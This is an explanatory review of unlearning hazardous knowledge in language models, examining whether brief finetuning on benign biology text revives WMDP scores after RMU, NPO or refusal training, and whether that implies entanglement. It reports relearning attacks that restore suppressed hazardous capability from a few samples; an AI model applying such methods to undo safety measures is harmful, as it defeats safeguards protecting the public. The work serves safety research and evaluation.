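# Retain-only finetuning as a test of entanglement between hazardous and benign knowledge after unlearning

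## Unlearning hazardous knowledge, and why unlearned models are finetuned to test them

Machine unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Research on it grew out of privacy law, which in some places gives people a right to have their records deleted, including records a model may have memorised. AI safety researchers later applied the idea to hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. They hope to remove it from language models while keeping ordinary knowledge of biology, chemistry and programming.

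Whether unlearning can remove hazardous knowledge without damaging benign knowledge depends partly on how the model stores the two. One test is to finetune the unlearned model briefly, using only harmless text from the same field, such as general biology. In some experiments the hazardous capability comes back. This may mean that the hazardous and benign knowledge are entangled, sharing representations, parameters or chains of inference, so that removing one damages the other. There are other possible explanations, and choosing among them requires some knowledge of how unlearning works and how researchers measure it.

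### Weights, activations and finetuning

A language model takes text as input and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are the billions of numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular input. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer uses the activations from the layer below to compute new ones for each token. Stored knowledge must therefore be in the weights, while the activations reflect what a given prompt has brought into use.

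Training works by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the model predicted some text, and each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Finetuning continues this process on a smaller collection of text after the main training. Because the model uses the same weights for many different texts, a finetuning step also changes its activations and predictions on texts outside the collection. This is why training on benign text can change a model's score on hazardous questions.

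Most unlearning methods for language models are a kind of finetuning. The loss trains the model to lose the knowledge in one set of examples or texts, called the forget set, while keeping the knowledge in another, called the retain set.

### The model that unlearning tries to imitate

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of successful unlearning. Suppose a developer has trained a model on a dataset $D$ and wants it to unlearn one part, the forget set $D_F$. The rest is the retain set, $D_R = D \setminus D_F$. Ideally, the unlearned model behaves like one trained only on $D_R$.

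Retraining on $D_R$ would reach this ideal by definition, but developers pretrain language models on trillions of tokens, and few can afford to repeat that for every deletion. The exceptions are artificial. In TOFU, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, the forget set consists of questions and answers about some of 200 invented authors. No real text mentions these authors, so the model meets them only in a short finetuning run, and repeating that run without some of them is cheap. (Such a retrained model can also serve as a control in finetuning experiments.)

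A further difficulty with hazardous knowledge is that nobody has a complete list of the training documents that contribute to it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) therefore treats the forget set as a sample, from which unlearning should generalise to a whole distribution of hazardous knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) sets a slightly different goal, which is that the model no longer exhibit or retain any of the knowledge in the forget corpus. A model that never saw the corpus could still fail this requirement if it inferred some of the content from other things it had learned.

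### Three methods and their losses

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training raises the logarithm of this probability, and gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set. With a retain term added, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

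The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the set named beneath it. The first term falls as the model assigns less probability to the forget texts, and the second falls as it assigns more to the retain texts. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each training step draws examples from both sets, computes the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The first term has no lower bound. Halving a probability lowers the term by the same amount whether the probability starts at one half or one in a million, so the optimiser keeps reducing the probability of the text long after the model has stopped producing it. General performance drops towards zero and the model writes gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. In their TOFU experiments, a retain term did not reliably prevent this, and anyone using gradient ascent had to stop early,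 at a point that was hard to predict.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their remedy. It derives from a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats each forget example as a rejected answer and does without the preferred one. With $\pi_0$ for the original model before unlearning, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

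The ratio compares the current probability of the forget text with its original probability. As the ratio goes to zero the loss goes to zero as well, and it cannot go lower. The gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight for each example,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_0^{\beta}},$$

which is 1 at the start and shrinks as the model unlearns that example. If the probability of an answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, $W$ is about 0.02 for $\beta = 1$ and about 0.77 for $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple logistic classifier Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO.

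In practice, NPO also needs the retain term described above. When Zhang and colleagues tried to unlearn 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, only NPO with a retain term came close to the retrained model on the forget set while keeping most of the general performance. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that NPO without the term collapsed quickly when used to unlearn hazardous knowledge, which is a much broader target than a few invented biographies.

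RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, ignores the model's output and works on its activations. Li and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model, pick one layer $\ell$, and draw a random vector $u$ of length 1, which stays fixed throughout. Write $M_\theta(t)$ for the activations of the changing model at layer $\ell$ on token $t$, and $M_0(t)$ for those of the frozen copy. The loss is

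$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t} \lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t} \lVert M_\theta(t) - M_0(t) \rVert^2\right],$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the text. On hazardous text the first term drags the activations towards $c\,u$, a meaningless vector that the constant $c$ makes large. On benign text the second term holds the activations where they were. The updates touch only the layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$. Later layers keep their original weights, but on hazardous text they now receive something close to noise and can do little with it.

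### The WMDP benchmark

Li and colleagues tested RMU on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark they published with it. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by academics and technical consultants. (The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the first release, *The WMDP Benchmark*, lists 4,157 questions and calls the unlearning method CUT, so older figures do not always match newer ones.) Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability, so it cannot lower its score merely by declining to answer.

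The benchmark comes with forget and retain corpora for biology and cybersecurity. The biology forget corpus consists of papers that the question writers used from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The biology retain corpus is a sample of general biology papers that excludes those in the forget corpus and is filtered by keyword. Both cybersecurity corpora consist of passages from GitHub, a code-hosting site, found by searching for offensive cybersecurity topics for the forget corpus and subjects such as databases and operating systems for the retain corpus. Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning in chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would justify the loss of general capability.

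They did not use their own retain corpora for RMU either. They chose Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because they report that the method worked better when the retain set differed clearly in content from the forget set, "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge". This is an early hint that benign text from the same field might bring hazardous knowledge back, though they gave no measurements for it.

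The scores before and after RMU, in percent, were as follows. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The biology scores fall sharply but stay slightly above chance. Łucki and colleagues count 1,273 biology questions, enough that guessing would score within about 2.4 points of 25% in 95% of cases. The models' cybersecurity scores were lower before unlearning and had less room to fall, and a smaller drop makes a recovery harder to detect. Łucki and colleagues therefore report their main results on biology.

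The small change in overall MMLU score hides damage to knowledge close to the unlearning target. In the first release, CUT left Zephyr-7B's college biology score almost unchanged (65.3% to 64.6%) but reduced its virology score from 52.4% to 22.9%, below chance. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with RMU and attributed it to using Wikitext, which gives the method no information for distinguishing hazardous biology from ordinary virology.

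WMDP is also, by design, only a proxy for hazardous capability. To keep the benchmark itself from being a danger, its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and exclude whatever experts flagged as sensitive. The WMDP paper argues that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into a working plan. Four-option questions can miss hazards that appear only in longer tasks. They can also reward memorisation, since many biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. A rise or fall on WMDP is evidence about a model's knowledge of a body of facts, and only indirectly about what someone could do with the model.

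### From low scores to finetuning

Even for those facts, a low score right after unlearning cannot show that they are gone from the weights. A model trained to answer "I don't know" would pass many tests of forgetting with none of its knowledge removed. RMU raises a subtler version of the same doubt, because noise at layer $\ell$ would ruin the answers even if the later layers still held the facts.

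Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct answer off the model's activations rather than its output. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. But RMU scrambles activations, so this result does not settle whether the weights still contain the knowledge. Li and colleagues conceded that, with changes to only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

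Finetuning can also test whether unlearning removed the knowledge. If it did, relearning should take about as much data and training as the original learning, but if the knowledge is still stored, a little training may be enough to make it usable again. Barez and colleagues note that early work on unlearning in vision models tracked how long a model took to relearn, as an indication of how thorough the unlearning was, and they list robustness to relearning among the standard dimensions of evaluation. The same experiment also measures a security risk, because anyone who can download a model's weights can finetune it, and some companies sell finetuning as a service.

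Finetuning an unlearned model on retain data would support quite different conclusions from finetuning it on forget data, and accounts of one early experiment disagree about which was used. Li and colleagues applied CUT to Mistral-7B, finetuned it on a cybersecurity corpus until the loss levelled off, and found that it recovered its performance on WMDP. They give the training data as the retain corpus in the text but as the forget set in the figure caption. Łucki and colleagues later cited the experiment as finetuning on forget data.

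Finetuning on forget data may show the model the answers to the test questions, so a higher score afterwards is expected, and only the speed of the increase is informative. Łucki and colleagues grant that relearning through further training is unavoidable, and base their argument on how little data it takes.

Researchers can also finetune an unlearned model on part of the forget data and test it on the rest. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this in 2024 and, according to Łucki and colleagues, chose training facts that had no direct bearing on the test facts. If the model recovers the test facts, it cannot simply have learned them from the finetuning text. But that text still comes from the hazardous distribution, so the recovery doesn't directly show how hazardous and benign knowledge are related.

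Retain-only finetuning uses only benign text, with nothing from the forget set. The text may come from the same field as the hazard, like the general-biology corpus, or from no particular field, like Wikitext. Łucki and colleagues tried both, as well as forget data, reasoning that text with little information about the hazardous material could not teach it. They found that benign text too can restore much of the lost score. Despite the name, the finetuning text need not be the retain set used during unlearning. The published RMU model used Wikitext as its retain set, so finetuning it on the general-biology corpus means training on text whose activations RMU never constrained. Some of the recovered score may therefore reflect ordinary biology knowledge that unlearning damaged by accident, and the virology scores suggest that there was a good deal of such damage.

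## The retain-only test and the argument drawn from it

In a retain-only test, a researcher scores a model on the same benchmark before unlearning, after unlearning, and again after finetuning the unlearned model on benign text from the field that contains the hazard. Any rise from the second score to the third counts as a revival, whatever its cause.

The size of a revival only means something next to the size of the drop. A gain of ten points undoes a quarter of a forty-point drop and most of a twelve-point one. Write $s_0$ for the original score, $s_u$ for the score after unlearning and $s_f$ for the score after finetuning. The recovered fraction is then

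$$R = \frac{s_f - s_u}{s_0 - s_u},$$

which is 0 if finetuning changed nothing and 1 if it restored the original score.

Łucki and colleagues provide an example. On the biology questions of WMDP, Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% originally, 29.9% after RMU, and 61.6% after finetuning on only 10 samples from the retain set. The recovered fraction is 31.7/34.5, or 0.92. With NPO the score went from 29.5% to 52.7%, for a recovered fraction of 0.66. With 1,000 samples both models recovered fully. (Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a recovery to 62.4% from five retain samples, but in the original table that figure comes from five samples of the forget set.)

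The fraction becomes unreliable when the drop is small. In the RMU example, an error of two points in the final score changes the fraction by 0.06. In the tests by Li and colleagues, RMU lowered the same model's cybersecurity score by only 15.8 points, so the same error would change the fraction by 0.13.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a measure with a similar name, the recovery rate. They finetune the unlearned model and the original model in the same way, then divide the unlearned model's score by the original's. They report rates of at least 88% for knowledge from pretraining, but they finetuned on part of the forget set, so this is not a retain-only result. The recovery rate is also on a different scale from the recovered fraction because it does not subtract the score left after unlearning. The RMU model above would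 have a rate of about 0.46 before any finetuning. An advantage of the recovery rate is that it uses a finetuned original model for comparison. Biology text might improve any model's answers a little, and the recovered fraction would count that improvement as recovery.

A stricter control applies the same finetuning to the unlearned model and to a reference model that has never seen the forget data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states that, ideally, benign text would not lead the reference model to the forgotten content. If it does, the return of that content in the unlearned model is weak evidence of what unlearning left behind. Building a reference model for WMDP would require a new pretraining run, and Łucki and colleagues relied on their choice of finetuning text instead.

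### An unlearning method with the same name

"Retain-only finetuning" is also the name of a simple unlearning method, often used as a baseline. The developer continues training the original model on the retain set, hoping it will forget the rest through disuse. The test instead starts from a model that has already undergone unlearning, and the researcher looks for a rise in the score.

The baseline does not work well. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) tested it on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy on the class to be forgotten fell from 93.98% to 47.67%, whereas a model retrained without that class scored 0.00%. When the test was to remove ten of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100, accuracy on those classes fell only from 75.88% to 64.96%. *Understanding Fine-Tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and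 colleagues, 2025) explains this failure for linear regression. Finetuning can bring the error on the remaining data to zero while the influence of the original training persists, because the loss does not penalise information about the forget set that the model retains.

Results from the two procedures are easy to confuse. The 47.67% was reached by a partial drop from a higher value, not by recovery from a lower one.

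### From a revival to entanglement

Łucki and colleagues concluded from their results that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge. To conclude that the hazardous knowledge is entangled with benign knowledge takes a longer argument:

1. The finetuning text does not supply the hazardous knowledge.
2. The benchmark score measures that knowledge, so a higher score means that the model can use it again.
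3. The knowledge was therefore still in the weights after unlearning.
4. Benign training made it usable again because it shares structure with benign knowledge.
5. The hazardous knowledge is therefore entangled with benign capability.

The inference to step 3 is fairly strong, and a definition from Deeb and Roger makes it precise. Let $Y$ be the answer to some question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the weights would have been the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the other answer been true. In symbols, $I(\theta_u; Y) = 0$, where $\theta_u$ is the weights after unlearning and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

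Now let $B$ be the benign text and $\theta_f$ the weights after finetuning. Finetuning computes $\theta_f$ from $\theta_u$ and $B$, and it cannot create information about $Y$ that neither of them contains. So

$$I(\theta_f; Y) \;\le\; I(\theta_u, B; Y) \;=\; I(\theta_u; Y) + I(B; Y \mid \theta_u).$$

The left-hand side is positive by step 2 and the last term is zero by step 1, so $I(\theta_u; Y)$ is positive, which is step 3.

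Because the last term is conditional on $\theta_u$, benign text can violate step 1 even if it omits every hazardous fact. A passage that reveals nothing about the answer by itself might still let a model infer it when combined with certain other knowledge the model has. Deeb and Roger limit their definition to answers that nobody could practically guess from general knowledge. They also filtered WMDP, because some of its questions test skills and others draw on the same facts as each other.

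The inequality does not involve benign knowledge, and it would still hold if the hazardous facts were stored in weights that no benign task used. Steps 1 to 3 therefore show only that unlearning did not remove the hazardous knowledge, and the case for entanglement depends entirely on step 4.

That step has a simple counterexample. Suppose a model stores hazardous and ordinary biology in entirely separate weights, and an unlearning method adds a mechanism that scrambles the activations whenever the input looks like biology. Finetuning on general biology will weaken this mechanism, because scrambling makes the text harder to predict. The hazardous answers will then return as well, even though the two kinds of knowledge share only the scrambling mechanism.

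Something like this can happen in practice. Łucki and colleagues also trained a version of Zephyr-7B to refuse hazardous questions, using direct preference optimization, an ordinary safety-training method. Its biology score fell to 27.9%, and finetuning on 10 retain samples brought it back to 57.0%, a recovered fraction of 0.80. Refusal training doesn't aim to remove knowledge, so a recovery this large doesn't require any special link between hazardous and benign biology.

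Links in the training data can nevertheless contribute to a revival. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), which introduced this family of experiments under the name "benign relearning", includes a simplified example with two keywords. The more strongly the keywords were correlated in the data, the easier it was to recover unlearned content by relearning only one of them. This is evidence that step 4 describes a real mechanism, but not that this mechanism explains the revivals on WMDP.

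Each step other than step 3, which merely follows from the two before it, has at least one rival explanation.

| Step | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| 1. The text does not supply the knowledge | The model learned the knowledge from the benign text, or inferred it by combining the text with what it still knew |
| 2. The score measures the knowledge | Finetuning improved the model's handling of the test format, or repaired ordinary biology that unlearning had damaged |
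| 4. Shared structure explains the revival | Unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, blocking its use, and finetuning lifted the block; or similar wording or lengthy training did the work |
| 5. The knowledge is entangled with benign capability | The unlearning method itself created the link |

Experiments give all four some support. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) compared unlearned and retrained knowledge-graph embeddings, which are models that represent facts as relations between entities. The retrained models also recovered forgotten facts after the benign update, so step 1 can fail even when the update contains none of those facts. On step 2, Feng and colleagues found that finetuning restored WMDP scores when they read off the most probable answer letter. They did not see a similar recovery when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, particularly for NPO. On step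 4, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* suggests that recovery depends on similar syntax rather than similar subject matter.

The rival explanation to step 5 is that benign and hazardous performance rise together because of the unlearning. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) tested 50 unlearning runs against the same finetuning attack. Forgetting achieved before the loss on retain data had risen by 0.1% survived the attack, while forgetting achieved later was usually reversible. This suggests that fragile forgetting comes with general damage to the model, and that finetuning reverses both. If so, the coupling would come from how the method changed the weights and may not have existed in the original model.

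But a failure of step 1 does not always count against entanglement. Feng and colleagues point out that the test assumes the retain and forget sets are independent. If they are not, unlearning one may damage the other, finetuning on benign text may reteach the hazardous material, and successful unlearning may be impossible. If a model can work out a hazardous fact from ordinary biology, the two are linked by inference, even if unlearning deleted the fact completely. Someone could accept that link as a form of entanglement and still reject step 3.

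### What the diagnosis would change

If hazardous and benign knowledge depend on shared structure, removing one will also remove some of the other. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes this as an intuition that needs testing. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) provided early support, finding that unlearning became harder the more entangled the forget and retain sets were in the original model's embedding space, the space of its internal representations.

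The standard definition of unlearning, equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, can also require the loss of useful capabilities. *Position* (2026) notes that if the forget set contributed to such a capability, the unlearned model must lose it to the extent that the retrained model lacks it. A method that keeps the capability may be very useful, but by this definition it is suppression or editing. A developer who cares about safety may not mind the distinction, provided that the hazardous knowledge remains inaccessible.

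When unlearning damages neighbouring subjects, the damage may still be avoidable. Li and colleagues used CUT, the method from the first release of WMDP, to unlearn whole subjects from Zephyr-7B. Unlearning law lowered the law score from 56.7% to 22.9%, but it also lowered the score in jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, from 71.3% to 32.4%. Unlearning physics hardly affected mathematics, which went from 34.6% to 33.5%, though mathematics had started less than ten points above chance. The law result could mean that law and jurisprudence are inseparable in the model, or that CUT is too imprecise to separate them. Li and colleagues saw room for more precise methods.

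Work on image classifiers gives them some support. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), the task was to forget aquarium fish while keeping four other classes in the same fish category. Several existing methods noticeably reduced accuracy on those four. The paper's own method cut training accuracy on aquarium fish to 0.00% while keeping accuracy high on the retained data, so strong overlap did not rule out selective forgetting. That result concerns outputs, though, and forgetting that survives later finetuning may be harder to achieve. For image generators, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) derives a trade-off between resistance to recovery and retention of other concepts, and the trade-off gets worse as the concepts become more entangled.

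If the knowledge was only suppressed, a better method might remove it at little cost. Two papers from 2026 are encouraging here:

- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) added a new component to RMU and found lower biology and cybersecurity scores after relearning than with RMU alone, with comparable MMLU scores.
- *RepSelect* (2026) tested its method on 15 combinations of model and dataset, and kept MMLU within 1–2% of the unmodified model. After a relearning attack, the probability of the unwanted answers remained further below its original level than with any competing method, by a factor of 4 to 40.

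The second result is smaller than it sounds. On one dataset, the reduction was only 13% per token. That compounds to a large reduction over a long answer, but the high ratios must partly reflect how little the competing methods achieved. Both papers still suggest that flaws in the methods caused at least some of the earlier fragility.

Deeb and Roger reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment. If unlearning fails because it has to protect benign knowledge, it should succeed once researchers stop protecting that knowledge. They applied RMU with increasing strength to questions about the years of historical events, until accuracy on the retain questions had dropped to 25%. Finetuning on some of the forgotten facts still recovered much of the rest, so the methods were evidently failing for some reason other than the need to protect benign knowledge.

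Suppression would give a developer reason to invest in better unlearning, whereas entanglement would mean accepting some loss of useful capability or turning to other safeguards, such as controls on who can use a model. The degree of entanglement probably differs between fields. Li and colleagues think most cybersecurity knowledge serves both attack and defence, but that some mainly offensive knowledge in biology could be removed without much harm to defensive work. Barez and colleagues worry that a model might rebuild a hazardous capability from the benign knowledge it keeps, a problem that would remain however much unlearning methods improved. The reason a model failed the test does not matter to someone deciding whether to release its weights, since an attacker could repeat the finetuning either way.

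### When the capability does not return

A recovered fraction near zero does not prove that the two kinds of knowledge are separate, because the hazardous knowledge may still be in the model. Deeb and Roger expect their own test to miss facts that a method has hidden in separate parts of the model, since recovering one would not help recover the others. Finetuning on benign text could miss them even more easily, because the text doesn't directly cover any of the hidden facts.

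The finetuning may also have been too weak. Deeb and Roger examined a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to make later finetuning difficult. After a more extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by finetuning the original model. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer samples when the finetuning text had the same format as the unlearning text. A null result from one learning rate and one kind of text is therefore weak evidence.

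Finally, strong entanglement can itself produce a null result. If unlearning destroys structure that hazardous and benign biology both depend on, finetuning on a few benign samples is unlikely to rebuild it, and both scores will stay low. The hazardous score would also stay low after a clean removal, so a researcher who sees no revival needs to check how much ordinary biology the model lost during unlearning.

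## What it means for two bodies of knowledge to be entangled

Inferring entanglement from a revival assumes that hazardous and benign knowledge share structure. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* defines two domains as entangled when they share representations, processing pathways or parameters. It distinguishes this from localization, which concerns where in the network knowledge is stored. Knowledge stored in only a few weights can still share all of them with other knowledge. For the retain-only test, it helps to separate four relations: overlapping activations, shared parameters, aligned gradients and inferential dependence.

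### Four relations

Two texts have overlapping activations if the model computes similar numbers while processing them. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives reasons to expect this overlap in dual-use subjects, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Benign and hazardous texts use the same vocabulary and syntax, and the early and middle layers build general concepts used in processing both. Their activations therefore diverge mainly in the later layers.

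Activations for hazardous and benign questions can overlap even in a late layer. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) recorded the activations of a finetuned Qwen2.5-14B in a late layer, just before it answered each question. They reduced the 5,120 dimensions to the two along which the activations varied most. The region that held 90% of the WMDP biology questions also held 43% of the virology questions from MMLU. The full activations may overlap less, because groups that overlap in two dimensions may be further apart in the rest.

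Two bodies of knowledge share parameters if the model uses the same weights for both. Ronchetti attributes some of this sharing to superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so a single neuron takes part in several unrelated features. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that nearly every weight matters at least somewhat for both forget and retain data, and considers only the ratio of its importance for each. Under that assumption, a yes-or-no test for shared parameters would find entanglement almost everywhere.

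Gradient alignment is closer to what the retain-only test measures. The gradient of a score is how fast the score changes as each weight increases. Two examples have aligned gradients if a training step that raises the score on one also raises it on the other. When a benign text and a hazardous question have aligned gradients, training the model on the text improves its answer to the question.

Finally, a hazardous fact depends inferentially on benign facts if it follows from them. This relation holds between the facts themselves, not between parts of a network, but it matters only if the model can carry out the inference.

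Two bodies of knowledge can share parameters without having aligned gradients. For example, a model with two weights could have a benign score of $w_1 + w_2$ and a hazardous score of $w_1 - w_2$. Both scores depend on both weights, but a gradient step on the benign score raises the two weights by the same amount, so the hazardous score doesn't change.

Facts can also be linked by inference without being linked inside the network. For example, if a village is in a certain canton and the canton is in Switzerland, it follows that the village is in Switzerland, even if a model stores the three facts in separate weights. Conversely, a model probably processes the biographies of the invented authors in TOFU in similar ways because they have much the same form, but one author's details do not follow from another's. *When Forgotten Facts Return* reports that a language model retrained without facts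 about such authors regains none of those facts under benign finetuning.

### The tangent kernel

The tangent kernel puts a number on gradient alignment. Write $f(x)$ for the model's score on an example $x$, and $\nabla f(x)$ for its gradient with respect to the weights. The kernel of two examples is the inner product of their gradients, which means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results:

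$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x').$$

Suppose that the score on a benign example $x_b$ falls short of its target by $r$. Under squared-error loss, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta\, r\, \nabla f(x_b)$. To a first approximation, the score on a hazardous example $x_h$ then changes by

$$\Delta f(x_h) \approx \eta\, r\, K(x_h, x_b).$$

The step raises the hazardous score when the kernel is positive and lowers it when the kernel is negative. In the two-weight model, the kernel is $1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-1) = 0$. The shortfall $r$ matters as much as the kernel, because a benign example that unlearning left undamaged produces no step, however closely its gradient aligns with the hazardous one.

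The kernel also shows how activations relate to gradients. Take a layer that multiplies its input activations $x$ by a matrix of weights, and let $\delta$ record how fast the score rises with each of the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is $\delta_i x_j$. For one token from each of two examples, this layer's contribution to the kernel is therefore

$$(x \cdot x')\,(\delta \cdot \delta').$$

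If the activations are perpendicular, the contribution is zero. But similar activations do not guarantee a large kernel, because the layer's outputs may affect the two scores in unrelated or opposite ways.

The kernel is easy to inspect in knowledge-graph embeddings because the model stores one row of numbers for each entity and each relation, and a fact's score depends only on the rows for its two entities and its relation. *When Forgotten Facts Return* traced the recovery of forgotten facts to the entity rows. The relation rows contributed little, even though all facts with the same relation share them. So the parameters that many facts share are not necessarily the ones that restore forgotten facts.

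For language models, the kernel is only an approximation. *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (2026) explains that the kernel describes a trained network when the network is infinitely wide and its training is linearised, meaning that the gradients keep their initial values. In networks of practical size, the gradients change as the model learns new features, and random sampling of the training data adds error. The approximation should be better for a short finetuning run because the weights change less.

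### A kernel account of benign relearning

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) use a token-level version of the kernel in what they call a candidate account of benign relearning. Their theory describes how later finetuning reverses behaviour that earlier finetuning instilled. They apply it to unlearning by letting $S$ be the probability that the model's completion does not express the target knowledge. Unlearning raises $S$, and a revival lowers it again.

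At any point in a completion, the model has a probability distribution over the next token. Huang and colleagues split this into two distributions. One, $\tilde\pi^+$, describes the next token in completions that will turn out to omit the knowledge, and the other, $\tilde\pi^-$, describes it in completions that will express it. Let $q$ be the probability at that point that the completion will omit the knowledge, and $p$ the distribution of the next token in the finetuning text. Finetuning then contributes to the change in $S$ a term proportional to

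$$q(1-q)\,(\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)^\top K\, p,$$

where $K$ is now a matrix that couples the tokens at the two positions. Huang and colleagues call the part after $q(1-q)$ the driving force. A further term, the rebound force, depends on the model's own distributions and makes a strongly instilled behaviour easier to reverse.

In a made-up example with a vocabulary of three tokens, the token probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in completions without the knowledge, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in completions with it, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in the benign text. If $K$ is the identity matrix, so that each token is coupled only to itself, the driving force is $0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = -0.24$. It is negative because the benign text is more like the completions that express the knowledge, so training on that text lowers $S$.

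On this account, unlearning can make the model unlikely to begin an answer that expresses the knowledge but leave intact $\tilde\pi^-$, its way of continuing such an answer. Finetuning on benign text that is more strongly coupled to those continuations can then restore the knowledge, even if the text contains no forgotten examples. The formula also implies that this recovery starts more slowly after thorough unlearning, since $q(1-q)$ falls from 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ to about 0.01 at $q = 0.99$.

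In this theory, two bodies of knowledge are entangled when their gradients align. The hazardous knowledge does not have to follow from the benign text, and the two can even be about different subjects if similar wording is enough to align their gradients. Huang and colleagues' own experiments were on safety training, sentiment and related behaviours. For evidence on unlearning, they cite the two-keyword example from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*.

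They also set two limits on the account. It covers methods that work on token probabilities, such as gradient ascent and NPO, but not RMU, which works on activations. It also covers only knowledge that the model acquired through finetuning, because it assumes that the relative structure of the kernel stays roughly stable, which they do not expect during pretraining. Knowledge of TOFU's invented authors meets this condition. The models tested on WMDP acquired their hazardous knowledge in pretraining, so the account does not explain the revival of that knowledge, even where the unlearning method was NPO.

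### Entanglement in the model and coupling from the edit

Activations, parameters and gradients for the two bodies of knowledge can be compared before or after unlearning. The results may differ because an unlearning method can itself add coupling. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* treats entanglement as a property of the original model, separate from the data and the unlearning algorithm.

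The scrambling mechanism from the counterexample to step 4 would align the gradients of hazardous and ordinary biology, which were unrelated before unlearning, because any training step that weakens the scrambling improves both scores. A researcher who computed the tangent kernel only on the unlearned model would find aligned gradients and might conclude that the knowledge itself was entangled.

Entanglement in the original model and inferential dependence limit what a better unlearning method could achieve, but this kind of coupling does not, since another method need not add it.

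### A linear illustration

A toy linear model shows how much the edit matters. Let $w$ be the weights, $b \cdot w$ the benign score and $h \cdot w$ the hazardous score, where $b$ and $h$ are unit vectors at an angle $t$. The gradients of the two scores are $b$ and $h$, so the tangent kernel is $b \cdot h = \cos t$. Unlearning changes the weights so that the hazardous score falls by 1. Finetuning then restores the benign score with the smallest possible change in the weights, which is also the change that gradient descent produces in a linear model.

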